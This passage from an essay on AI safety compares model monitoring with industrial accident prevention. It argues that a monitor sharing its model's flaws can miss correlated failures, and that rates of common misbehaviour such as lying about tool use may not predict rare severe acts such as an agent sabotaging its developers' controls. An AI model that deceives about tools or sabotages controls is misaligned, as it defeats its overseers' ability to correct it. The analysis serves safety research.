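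Failures of different copies are also correlated, because a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas an exhausted crew endangers only one ferry. A monitor that uses the same model or a closely related one may share the flaw and miss the failures it is supposed to catch. In the WildChat study, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade answers from that model and its successors, which was practical, but the grader may have missed failures for this reason. If a model and its monitor share a flaw, multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail, as Hopkins warned about barriers that fail together.

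AI companies can now forecast common, already named types of misbehaviour better than any safety survey has been shown to forecast accidents. A survey with a correlation of 0.24 helps an inspector choose which sites to visit, but a company whose forecasts have a median error of 1.5 can predict roughly how many users a problem will affect.

For severe failures that have happened once or never, the advantage largely disappears. OpenAI's method cannot forecast them, and nobody has checked Jones and colleagues' extrapolation at the scale where they would occur. A low rate of lying about tools may also be a poor guide to the chance that an agent will sabotage its developers' controls, much as a low injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of explosions at Texas City. Researchers would have to show that models which do worse on the common failures also do worse on the severe ones. They could start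 by deliberately giving models different degrees of a dangerous tendency and checking whether ordinary tests rank them correctly.
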